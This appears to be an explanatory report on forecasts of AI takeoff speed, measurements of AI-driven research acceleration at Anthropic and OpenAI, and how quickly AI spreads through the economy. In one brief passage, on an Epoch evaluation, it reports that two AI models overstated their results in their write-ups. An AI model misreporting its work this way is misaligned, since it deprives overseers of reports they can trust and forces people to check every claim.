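| Situational Awareness, 2024 | AI can do all AI research | Vastly superhuman AI | Perhaps under a year | AI labour speeds up algorithms tenfold |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2025 | AI can do all coding | Superintelligence | About a year | AI greatly shortens the research people would need to do |
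| Forethought, 2025 | 900 times as much research labour | No fixed end | At least three years of progress in one (about 60%) | Software progress is initially about eight times as fast |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI outperforms the best human research staff | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | Possibly months | The recent acceleration continues |
| Patel, November 2026 | AI matches the best AI researchers | AI matches the best experts in every field | A little over a year | AI research resembles mathematics |

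Most recent estimates fall between a few months and a few years, which Bostrom would call a moderate takeoff. Patel's estimate ends when AI reaches the top of the human range, which is where a stricter definition of takeoff would begin. *AI 2027* measures takeoff from when AI can do all the coding, although AI might still choose research directions badly at that point. Measuring from the later point when AI can do all of AI research would give a shorter takeoff for the same events.

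People also confuse years of progress with calendar years. If AI makes research ten times as fast, a forecast that superintelligence is ten years of human research away is consistent with a forecast that it will arrive one year after research is automated.

"A decade of progress in a year" has two meanings. Aschenbrenner meant a decade of progress in algorithms. Davidson and Houlden count progress from chips and software together and attribute half of it to software, so his decade equals five years of progress by their measure. Their simulation puts the chance of at least five years of progress in one year between 18% and 57%. His forecast is therefore within the range they take seriously, though it sounds far more extreme than theirs. They also gave roughly a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion faster than the median forecast behind *AI 2027*.

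Other disagreements remain even when forecasts use the same units. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software intelligence explosion would continue beyond one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress, whereas Davidson and Houlden expect at least several. Only 49% of Tadepalli's simulations of the period before full automation showed acceleration. Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) defends a forecast of decades, though that forecast is mainly about how long society takes to put AI to use.

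### What AI researchers expect

Surveys of AI researchers give longer times than most of these forecasts. In the *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 298 researchers estimated how likely machine intelligence was to make global technological progress dramatically faster, for example by a factor of ten, once machines could outperform people at every task. The median answer was 20% within two years of that point and 80% within thirty. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a questionnaire from 2012 and 2013 in which experts expected superintelligence to follow human-level AI in less than thirty years.

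Opinions in the 2023 survey varied too widely around the median to support any one estimate of the length of takeoff. Of the 299 researchers who judged an argument for an intelligence explosion, 29% thought it likely or quite likely to be right, 24% gave it about an even chance, and 47% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

The 2023 question is also hard to compare with the forecasts because the period it asks about starts so late. It starts when machines outperform people at every task, which would require excellent robots, and AI could automate its own research long before then. In Aschenbrenner's scenario, most of the takeoff would be over by the time the researchers' two years began. But the period also ends late, because a tenfold rise in the pace of technology as a whole requires laboratories and factories as well as software.

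AI researchers have no special record of success at forecasting AI progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 of them, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Sarma and colleagues also note that rewording a question can shift researchers' answers by ten to fifteen years.

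### The record of past forecasts

The missed date in mathematics is part of a broader pattern. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting world events) underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

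Todd included his own mistakes, such as his August 2025 prediction that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had reached 94% by September. Most forecasters expected AI to complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026, and it did so in April. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue reached the superforecasters' end-of-year figure by July, but Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies may prove too high.

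Some forecasters did better. In the survey examined in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On a computer-use test, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The only large miss was on a cybersecurity test, where AI scored 20 percentage points higher than expected. Forecasters may therefore have been reasonably good at predicting the next year of progress and much worse at predicting the year after.

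According to Todd's scores, AI progress has gone at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, which makes that scenario one of the more accurate forecasts. This weakens a common objection to forecasts of a fast takeoff, that people who expect rapid AI progress always overestimate it. The same forecasters' views on takeoff are therefore worth considering.

But the forecasts that Todd scored all concern what AI would do or earn by a certain date, not how long it would take to go from human level to far beyond it. Nobody has a track record on that question. Progress can also be faster than people expected without accelerating. Todd attributes many of his own errors to doubting, in early 2025, that the previous year's faster trend would last. It did last, and that was enough to prove him wrong without any further acceleration.

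The scores suggest how far off a forecast of a one-year takeoff might be if the usual errors carried over. Todd estimates that events company leaders expected within six months tended to happen within six to eighteen. The same error would turn one year into one to three. If progress ran at 70–90% of the expected pace, as it has for the *AI 2027* forecast, twelve months would become 13 to 17. Neither correction accounts for whether AI research would run short of computing power once AI does all the work, because none of the forecasts that people have been able to check depended on that.

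## What has been measured inside AI companies

Suppose AI doubles the pace at which a company improves its models. If the pace stays there, the speed-up is one-off. If better models then help even more, the pace may rise to three and later five times its old level, and the speed-up is growing. A software intelligence explosion also requires the pace to keep rising even if the company stops adding chips. Nobody could tell these three cases apart in the first year from the pace alone, and the best measurements from inside AI companies cover about one year.

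### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most detailed measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse the data.

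According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR saw benchmark scores for Anthropic's unreleased models and the dates on which most employees could start using them. METR neither asked for nor received access to the models themselves, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests. A model that Anthropic never releases can still help build the next one, so public release dates alone give a misleading picture of the company's pace.

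Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team said it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

Outsiders can see only part of the evidence, a benchmark index. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and Anthropic keeps its own version. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores on this index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

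The interval covers only uncertainty about each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions, such as how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. An estimate of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration, so the index alone is weak evidence for a doubling. METR also relied on evidence it could not publish.

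The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. Bot Mutiny describes two explanations METR gives for the gap. Anthropic's scores before October 2025 may understate how good its models were, which would make the later rise look too steep. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do, in which case its own scores are probably the better guide to real progress. METR did not settle which is right. The size of the estimate matters because a company that goes 1.4 times as fast gains less than five months of extra progress a year.

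### A jump or a faster trend

Part of the rise came with a single model, Claude Mythos Preview, which did much better than its predecessors. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic as saying that the gains it could identify came from human research, not AI assistance. Anthropic interviewed the people involved to confirm this but kept the details of the advance secret. If this is correct, one of the largest improvements in the period is not an example of AI speeding up AI research.

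The scores of Anthropic's unreleased models continue along the steeper line, which makes it hard to maintain that progress jumped with Mythos and then continued at its old rate. Including the latest of these models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, acknowledges that someone who looks only at public models can still argue for a single jump, which can make an average rate look faster even if nothing else has changed.

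The data also fit a mixture of the two, with a jump at Mythos followed by a steeper slope. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of comments on the forum LessWrong, includes a version of METR's graph that an AI model redrew this way, in which the later slope is 1.63 times the earlier one. This is an informal fit to a small number of models, but it suggests that the lasting change in pace may be smaller than a factor of 1.9. Anthropic had also progressed rather slowly for a while before late 2025, which may exaggerate the contrast.

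The speed-up might be confined to work with clear answers. Epoch AI's study found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It did not find the same acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that models take without external tools, but Epoch had too little early data on that test to detect a change reliably. METR's estimate is similarly limited to well-specified tasks.

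### How much of the speed-up AI caused

Even a lasting speed-up could have causes other than AI. To find AI's share, METR had to estimate how fast Anthropic would have improved without it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration. Staff growth was harder to rule out, and one researcher METR interviewed thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

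METR judged that causes other than AI probably played a large part in Anthropic's speed-up in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of it, perhaps 80%. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the extra progress, then without AI the company would be going about 1.2 times as fast as before. The 80% is METR's subjective estimate, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on the share.

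METR's finding about training compute leaves out the compute that researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that this omission is important. If AI lets researchers write and test more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to give them more chips to test the ideas on. Tadepalli uses a simple model by Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (compute for experiments)^0.45

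AI would have to multiply research labour by 3.5 to double the pace of software progress if the compute for experiments stayed fixed. Doubling both labour and compute would also double the pace. AI would then account for 55% of the speed-up and the extra compute for 45%. Dividing METR's 80% in the same proportions attributes 44% of the total speed-up to AI and 36% to compute, leaving 20% for other causes.

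Tadepalli infers the increase in experiment compute from Anthropic's incentives rather than measuring it. He also assumes that each additional chip costs Anthropic the same. But Anthropic may have to take chips away from training or from paying customers, and if the cost of doing that rises quickly, Anthropic would add less compute and AI's share would be larger. By his calculation, AI's share would reach 80% only if every doubling of experiment compute made further compute about two and a half times as expensive.

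The two shares are partly answers to different questions. The counterfactual standard used for tracing harms compares what happened with what would have happened without AI. If Anthropic added the chips only because AI had given its researchers more experiments to run, then without AI it would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra compute, so AI could still be responsible for the full 80%. But Tadepalli's split is more informative about a software intelligence explosion, which has to work with a fixed stock of chips. In his model, an AI that doubles research labour raises software progress by only 46% if the company adds no compute.

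Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, has calculated how much AI must be helping individual researchers. A model's ability depends on both training compute and algorithms. If each used to supply half of Anthropic's progress, and training compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) puts the required speed-up in algorithms at roughly two to three times.

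Cotra then assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally, so labour has to rise by the square of the speed-up, or about four to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner, so AI has to help more and more to maintain the new pace. Allowing for this, Cotra estimates that AI now multiplies research labour by around ten, as if each researcher could do ten days' work in one day.

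Anthropic's staff gave a similar figure. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. But they voted with emoji, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. In a review published in May, METR (2026) had already found that an earlier survey of Anthropic's staff provided little evidence, because it had too few participants, its answer options were too coarse, and METR's previous research had shown that people find it difficult to answer such questions accurately.

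The agreement between Cotra's figure of ten and the staff's figure of twelve is less reassuring if Tadepalli is right. If Anthropic increased its experiment compute in step with labour, AI would initially have needed to make researchers only two to three times as fast. Either the staff's estimate would then be far too high, or they would be losing most of the benefit of working faster because they had to wait for results.

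This dispute also affects estimates of how well labour can replace computing. One of Whitfill and Wu's models suggested that the elasticity of substitution between the two is close to 0. The speed-up would contradict that result if AI labour produced most of it without a matching increase in experiment compute, but not if experiment compute grew in step. Anthropic's records of how it divided its chips would therefore be more useful than another estimate of its overall pace.

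### What Anthropic withheld and what it announced

METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep other companies from using it to speed up their own work. METR could tell readers where a redaction mattered but not what had been removed. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

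The published benchmark index is compatible with anything from almost no acceleration to nearly a tripling. The redactions cover the evidence that persuaded most of the team that the acceleration was about twofold, METR's reasons for attributing most of the present speed-up to AI, and its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Full publication would have let outside experts debate this evidence, though it might not have settled these questions, because much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and METR and Anthropic's researchers were themselves unsure how to combine it.

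METR's access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts. According to Brinsa, Anthropic wrote in the public version of its August 2026 risk report that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just under two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

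Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for faster AI progress. As Cotra summarises it, the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and can plausibly attribute the change to AI. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

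In early November, Anthropic stated in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A few days before the amendment, Cotra had concluded that the company appeared to have already crossed the threshold.

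Different baselines may explain part of this disagreement. METR compared the recent pace with an average over 19 months, whereas the policy uses the fastest sustained rate. If Anthropic progressed unevenly in those months, doubling its average pace would take less of a speedup than doubling its fastest. Even so, almost four months passed between the July models and the announcement. The company had detailed records of its own research and a direct interest in the answer, but still could not say with confidence when AI had doubled its pace.

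### Agents at OpenAI

OpenAI has published more about what its AI agents do each day than about how fast its models improve as a result. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

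In mid-August, experiments per researcher at OpenAI reached their highest level since the company began counting in January 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Agents also took over so much troubleshooting that several teams stopped holding the sessions where researchers brought their problems. But people had to step in at least once in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully.

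A follow-up in November, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), reported how often agents succeeded at tasks that researchers handed to them. Of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed an estimated 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for serving models to users.

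These averages depend on which tasks researchers hand over to agents. The rise from 23% to 46% understates the agents' progress if researchers gave them harder work as they improved, and overstates it if researchers learned what agents are bad at and stopped asking for it. The 46% also leaves out all the work that researchers kept for themselves, so it doesn't mean that AI can do 46% of AI research.

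*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and that some used up to $23,000. Over 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000 a year per researcher. OpenAI probably wouldn't provide this much AI if its researchers found it useless, but heavy use doesn't measure how much faster the models improve. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these measures because AI research has many potential bottlenecks.

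### Longer tasks

METR's time horizons allow comparison over several years, and anyone can check them against public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and the best public models reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

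The 131-day doubling time in Tadepalli's model of an intelligence explosion is about a fifth longer. The difference is only a small hint of acceleration, and the two figures come from different sets of tasks. A constant doubling time, however short, means exponential growth at a steady rate.

Each doubling of the time horizon may not represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that tasks get harder for AI in proportion to the logarithm of the time people need. Among tasks that take people about 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore required a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If the horizon kept doubling at the same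 rate after it passed 30 minutes, AI's underlying ability must have been growing faster than before.

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long each task takes people, which METR had treated as known exactly. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the estimates of human times were systematically off. It remains untested whether METR's human testers were more skilled on the harder tasks, which could distort the doubling time as well.

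The new evaluation also included tasks that require judgement, and AI did worse on those. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is part of AI research, so the first result is direct evidence that the time horizon doesn't capture some of that research.

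### Inventing a training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI evaluation of a more demanding part of research. AI agents had to discover a new machine-learning technique that worked as well as one from a recent human paper, which they had never seen. That paper's technique, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, trains a model to teach itself from its earlier mistakes.

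The agents ran experiments using thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The best attempt, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models with prior knowledge of the technique did better, but neither fully solved the task.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to AI because Epoch chose a technique that had succeeded, while most human attempts to invent a training method presumably fail. A group of good researchers with the same goal and budget might also have achieved only a fraction of the gain, and Epoch's result would be easier to interpret if such a group had tried. A single technique is also a small sample. But the exaggerated write-ups would be a problem on any task, because a company that can't trust its agents' reports needs people to check them.

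*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., July 2026) reported a similar finding. Agents worked on two research questions from unpublished work and did all the engineering themselves. The researchers who had done the unpublished work rejected both of the agents' results.

Anthropic's pace could still have doubled despite these failures. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more of them. Another, whom Tadepalli quotes, felt limited only by ideas and computing power, no longer by code. AI can remove the delay in testing people's ideas without producing good ideas itself. The speed-up would eventually run out once researchers could test every idea as soon as they had it.

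### Which kind of speed-up this is

The evidence from Anthropic favours a lasting speed-up over a single jump, mainly because the unreleased models continued the steeper trend. It does not show that the pace is still rising. METR's main analysis compares one average rate before October 2025 with one after it, so it can't detect a change within the past year.

Successive estimates of the speed-up have risen. Mowshowitz cites a figure of at least 1.5 from one of Anthropic's reports on a new model, then about 1.7 from another, before METR's 1.9. The later figures are improved estimates of largely the same period, so they rose because people learned more about the speed-up, not because it grew by a quarter in a few weeks.

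AI's contribution seems to have grown. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate between March and October, and METR thinks AI went from one cause among several in late 2025 to the main one a year later. But a growing contribution doesn't necessarily produce a growing speed-up, because by Cotra's reasoning, AI has to help more each month just to keep progress at the doubled pace.

No company has yet measured a self-sustaining explosion, and these data could not have revealed one. Anthropic and OpenAI kept adding chips and staff throughout the period, so nobody knows what their pace would have been if either had stayed fixed. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* distinguishes the growing delegation of research to AI from recursive self-improvement, which it defines as a process that needs no human intervention. People still choose research priorities and decide which results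 to pursue. A single figure for overall pace also can't show whether efficiency and capability are each improving fast enough to meet the two conditions for acceleration.

The case for expecting an intelligence explosion rests on extrapolation. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive projection gives superintelligence within a year. Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extends Anthropic's internal figures and finds that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. METR saw no clear bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next twelve months. Tadepalli attributes this to Anthropic's ability to keep buying compute for experiments. If that is the reason, the lack of a bottleneck is not evidence that software progress could keep accelerating without more compute.

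A second year of data would show whether the pace is still rising. To learn whether it could rise without more chips, outsiders would need to know how much compute each company uses for experiments. Companies now keep this secret, but compulsory reporting could reveal it. If the pace kept rising for a year while experiment compute stayed flat, that would be the first strong evidence of a software intelligence explosion.

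## How quickly new abilities reach society

AI research could speed up tenfold inside a company while life outside barely changed. Most harms people expect from AI, such as lost jobs or wrong diagnoses, happen only when somebody puts it to use, and a new ability usually has to go through several steps before then.

A new AI ability tends to have its largest effects on jobs and prices when organisations restructure around it, which is often the slowest step in its adoption. Suppose a company trains a model that can assess insurance claims as well as an experienced clerk. The company's own staff use it first, perhaps for months. After the model's release, a software firm builds it into a product that can read an insurer's files. Insurers decide whether to buy the product, and their clerks learn when to trust it. Eventually an insurer may reorganise the whole department so that a small team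 handles only the claims the software can't settle.

### The case for decades

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument that new AI abilities will reach society slowly. They distinguish four stages: invention, which produces new methods such as language models; innovation, which turns methods into products; adoption, the decision by a person or firm to use a product; and diffusion, the wider process by which adoption spreads. They argue that each stage has its own speed limit, so large economic effects would take decades even if AI methods improved arbitrarily fast.

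The limits on adoption are tightest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor had earlier compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to predict how individuals will behave, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most relied on decades-old statistical techniques, and none used transformers. One reason for such caution is that complex models can fail in ways that testing doesn't reveal. A sepsis prediction tool from the health software company Epic did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It had been trained to use signals that included whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in testing it partly relied on the diagnosis it was supposed to make.

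Learning by trial and error is also slower when the errors can kill people. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human by playing against itself for a few hours. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop, in which better software let them drive in harder conditions and collect better data. The process took more than two decades because developers couldn't safely run mediocre software on thousands of roads.

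Electricity, which the economist Paul David studied, is a historical example of a technology that spread slowly. According to *The Dynamo, the Computer and ChatGPT*, only 3% of American homes had electric lighting in 1900, two decades after the invention of the light bulb, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. As Rinehart (2026) explained in testimony to the US Senate, factories had been designed around one large engine that drove all the machines through belts, so replacing the engine with an electric motor brought little benefit. The large gains came nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, once owners had laid out their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

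Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours. In a later guide to their argument, they add that almost a year after OpenAI put its first "thinking" models into ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users chose one on any given day.

The comparison with electricity has a weakness, however. First adoption of AI might take decades, but improvements could reach existing users in days. A firm that already uses an AI product can get a much better model through an overnight update, just as a rewired factory could get a better supply from an improved power station without further rebuilding. The firm would still have to reorganise its work to use abilities that earlier models lacked, so the update wouldn't have its full effect at once.

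### Why Narayanan and Kapoor reject fast takeoff

Narayanan and Kapoor think the most important bottlenecks lie outside the AI system, so self-improvement wouldn't remove them. A better algorithm doesn't shorten the time patients need to respond to a drug in a trial. Much of an organisation's knowledge exists only in its employees' heads, and privacy rules may stop an AI company from learning it. Some knowledge can come only from experiments on people or economies, and societies are unlikely to let AI companies scale these up rapidly.

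In 2025 they also thought that AI was nowhere near recursive self-improvement. They pointed to unsolved research problems and to AI researchers' habit of crowding around fashionable ideas, as when the field neglected neural networks for decades. METR's finding that AI has helped to double Anthropic's pace weakens their argument that recursive self-improvement is far off, but not their argument about outside bottlenecks. They acknowledge in a footnote that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

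Even if new abilities spread slowly through society, a takeoff inside one company could be fast. An AI company faces few of the usual barriers to adopting its own models, because the people who build them also use them and can reorganise their own work. OpenAI's researchers already use far more AI than almost any outside firm would pay for.

*AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, makes a different objection. It argues that effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this doesn't show AI is continuous with past technologies. A slow start would be expected under either view, so later evidence will be more informative.

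### A century of technology in a decade

In Forethought's paper on preparing for an intelligence explosion, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse say they think AI would probably bring a century's worth of progress across technology as a whole in less than ten years. Their argument starts from the growth of research labour. Each year, the cost of running a model of given ability has been falling about tenfold, and the computing power available to run models has been growing about 2.5-fold. The number of AI workers of a given ability can therefore grow about 25-fold a year, whereas human research effort grows by about 4%.

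This growth would have little visible effect until shortly before AI caught up with human researchers. Suppose AI contributes 1% as much research effort as people do. A year later it contributes 25% as much, and total research effort has risen by about a quarter. After another year it contributes more than six times as much as people, and the total has risen almost sixfold since the year before. Research output would rise by less than effort, because experiments and tasks that AI can't do would limit it.

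MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the acceleration to be uneven. Mathematics and computational biology could advance quickly because researchers can do much of the work by reasoning or simulation, while particle physics and drug development would still depend on slow or expensive experiments. They also expect industry to expand explosively. That could happen if AI learned to direct robots that build factories and more robots, since output would no longer depend on the number of human workers. But the robots would have to be far more capable than today's, and ordinary factories would have to build the first generation.

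Narayanan and Kapoor agree with MacAskill and Moorhouse that people and institutions adapt slowly. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a tenfold acceleration of technology to a century in which everyone was awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If the Cold War had gone ten times as fast, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Narayanan and Kapoor think slow institutions hold back AI's effects. MacAskill and Moorhouse think many of the effects would arrive anyway, leaving institutions too little time to deal with them.

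Which view is right depends partly on whether AI can itself do the work of diffusion. For example, AI could write the software that connects a model to an insurer's files and train the clerks to use it. New companies could also organise themselves around AI from the start and take customers from older companies that never adapted. But a new insurer still needs a licence and a reputation, and AI may not be able to help it get either much faster.

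### Adoption and output in 2026

The US Census Bureau has the longest record of AI adoption by businesses, from a survey that asks firms whether they have used AI in the past two weeks. *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) gives the early results, and *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the health care consultancy Kent Applied, gives the recent ones. *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026) breaks the results down by firm size. The St. Louis Fed's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) and *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), a survey of nearly 6,000 executives, give much higher figures.

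| Measure | Date | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|
| Used AI to produce goods or services (Census) | September 2023 | 3.7% |
| The same question | Late 2025 | about 10% |
| Used AI in any part of the business (Census) | November 2025 | 17.3% |
| The same question | Around 1 October 2026 | 24.6% |
| The same question, firms with at least 250 employees | October 2026 | 40.7% |
| Paid for an AI product (St. Louis Fed) | September 2026 | more than half |
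| Actively use AI, in four countries (Yotzov and colleagues) | Published February 2026 | 69% |

Part of the rise since 2023 came from the Census Bureau broadening its survey question in November 2025, so figures from before and after that change aren't comparable. The St. Louis Fed's figure appears to come from customers of the finance company Ramp, who may not be typical of American businesses.

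If adoption kept rising by about eight percentage points a year, as it has since November 2025, 90% of American businesses would be using AI in about eight years. This estimate is rough because adoption often speeds up in the middle and slows near the end. Adoption at that pace would be much faster than the electrification of factories but much slower than a one-year takeoff.

Most of this use is light. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported that it had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. They expected it to raise productivity by an average of 1.4% over the next three years. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) reports another survey, which found that adoption in the United States was widespread but shallow and that measured gains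 were smaller than executives perceived.

So far, AI has affected American output more through the building of data centres than through the use of AI. *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) used the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy to estimate the effect of the data centre boom. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment exceeded its earlier trend by 1.3% of GDP. This had raised GDP by only about 0.3%, because most of the equipment came from abroad. Including the boom in AI shares, the effect was about 0.6%, because people spend more when their investments gain value.

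Furman's simulation left out any gains in productivity from using AI, which he called "debatable and not large". Feng (2026) reports in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?") that Furman had guessed in July that AI might have added about half a percentage point to productivity in total since 2019. He expected productivity growth to rise from about 1.5% a year to 2.5%, not to the 10% that some people in Silicon Valley hope for. By his account, perhaps a tenth of firms had made large gains from AI, most weren't using it at scale, and some had become less productive because they had hired many people to work out how to use it.

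Benefits, like harms, are difficult to trace to AI, and economists disagree about whether it has raised productivity. *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports the view that firms are starting to benefit from years of costly preparation. According to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, the economist Alex Imas also saw signs of AI in the national figures by March. But *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), by Federal Reserve economists, attributes the recent rise in productivity mainly to factors that predate generative AI.

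The 2026 data fit Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast well. They barely test MacAskill and Moorhouse's, because the two forecasts would diverge clearly only once AI does as much research as people do, and it does not yet. If AI did most of the world's research for several years and productivity still grew by only 2.5% a year, MacAskill and Moorhouse would be wrong about how easily research turns into technology and industry.

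### How the speed of diffusion affects attribution

Harms are easier to trace to AI when it spreads slowly, because some people start using it long before others. About three quarters of American businesses still report no use of AI, so researchers can compare them with the rest, although the comparison is imperfect because businesses that use AI tend to be larger. If hospitals adopted a diagnostic tool at different times over ten years, researchers could check whether errors rose in each hospital after it began using the tool.

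But by the time the results are ready, they may describe models several generations old. If a harm takes three years to show up in the data and the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, by then the newest models will complete tasks about a thousand times as long. Some findings, such as evidence that doctors rarely question a computer's diagnosis, would still apply to them, but a count of the old model's errors probably would not. Updates also make comparisons harder, because a hospital's records may show ten years of using the same product even though the model inside it has changed twenty times.

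Fast adoption gives researchers evidence about newer models but makes it harder to compare users with non-users. If nine in ten hospitals adopted an AI tool within a year, the rest might be small or poor, and their patients might have fared differently anyway. Firms that don't use AI can also be affected by it through competition. Suppose two translation agencies each earn $1 million a year, and one uses AI to take $300,000 of business from the other. The user now earns $600,000 more than the non-user, twice what it gained. Researchers who treated the non-user as unaffected would overstate the gain and miss the other agency's loss.

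Harmful uses may spread much faster than useful ones. As Narayanan and Kapoor noted in May 2026, attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt a technology. Their case that society can cope with misuse therefore rests on the balance between attackers and defenders, rather than on slow diffusion. A fraudster can use a new voice-cloning model on the day of its release, against people who have never used AI. If fraudsters everywhere did so in the same month, there might be no unexposed group left for comparison.

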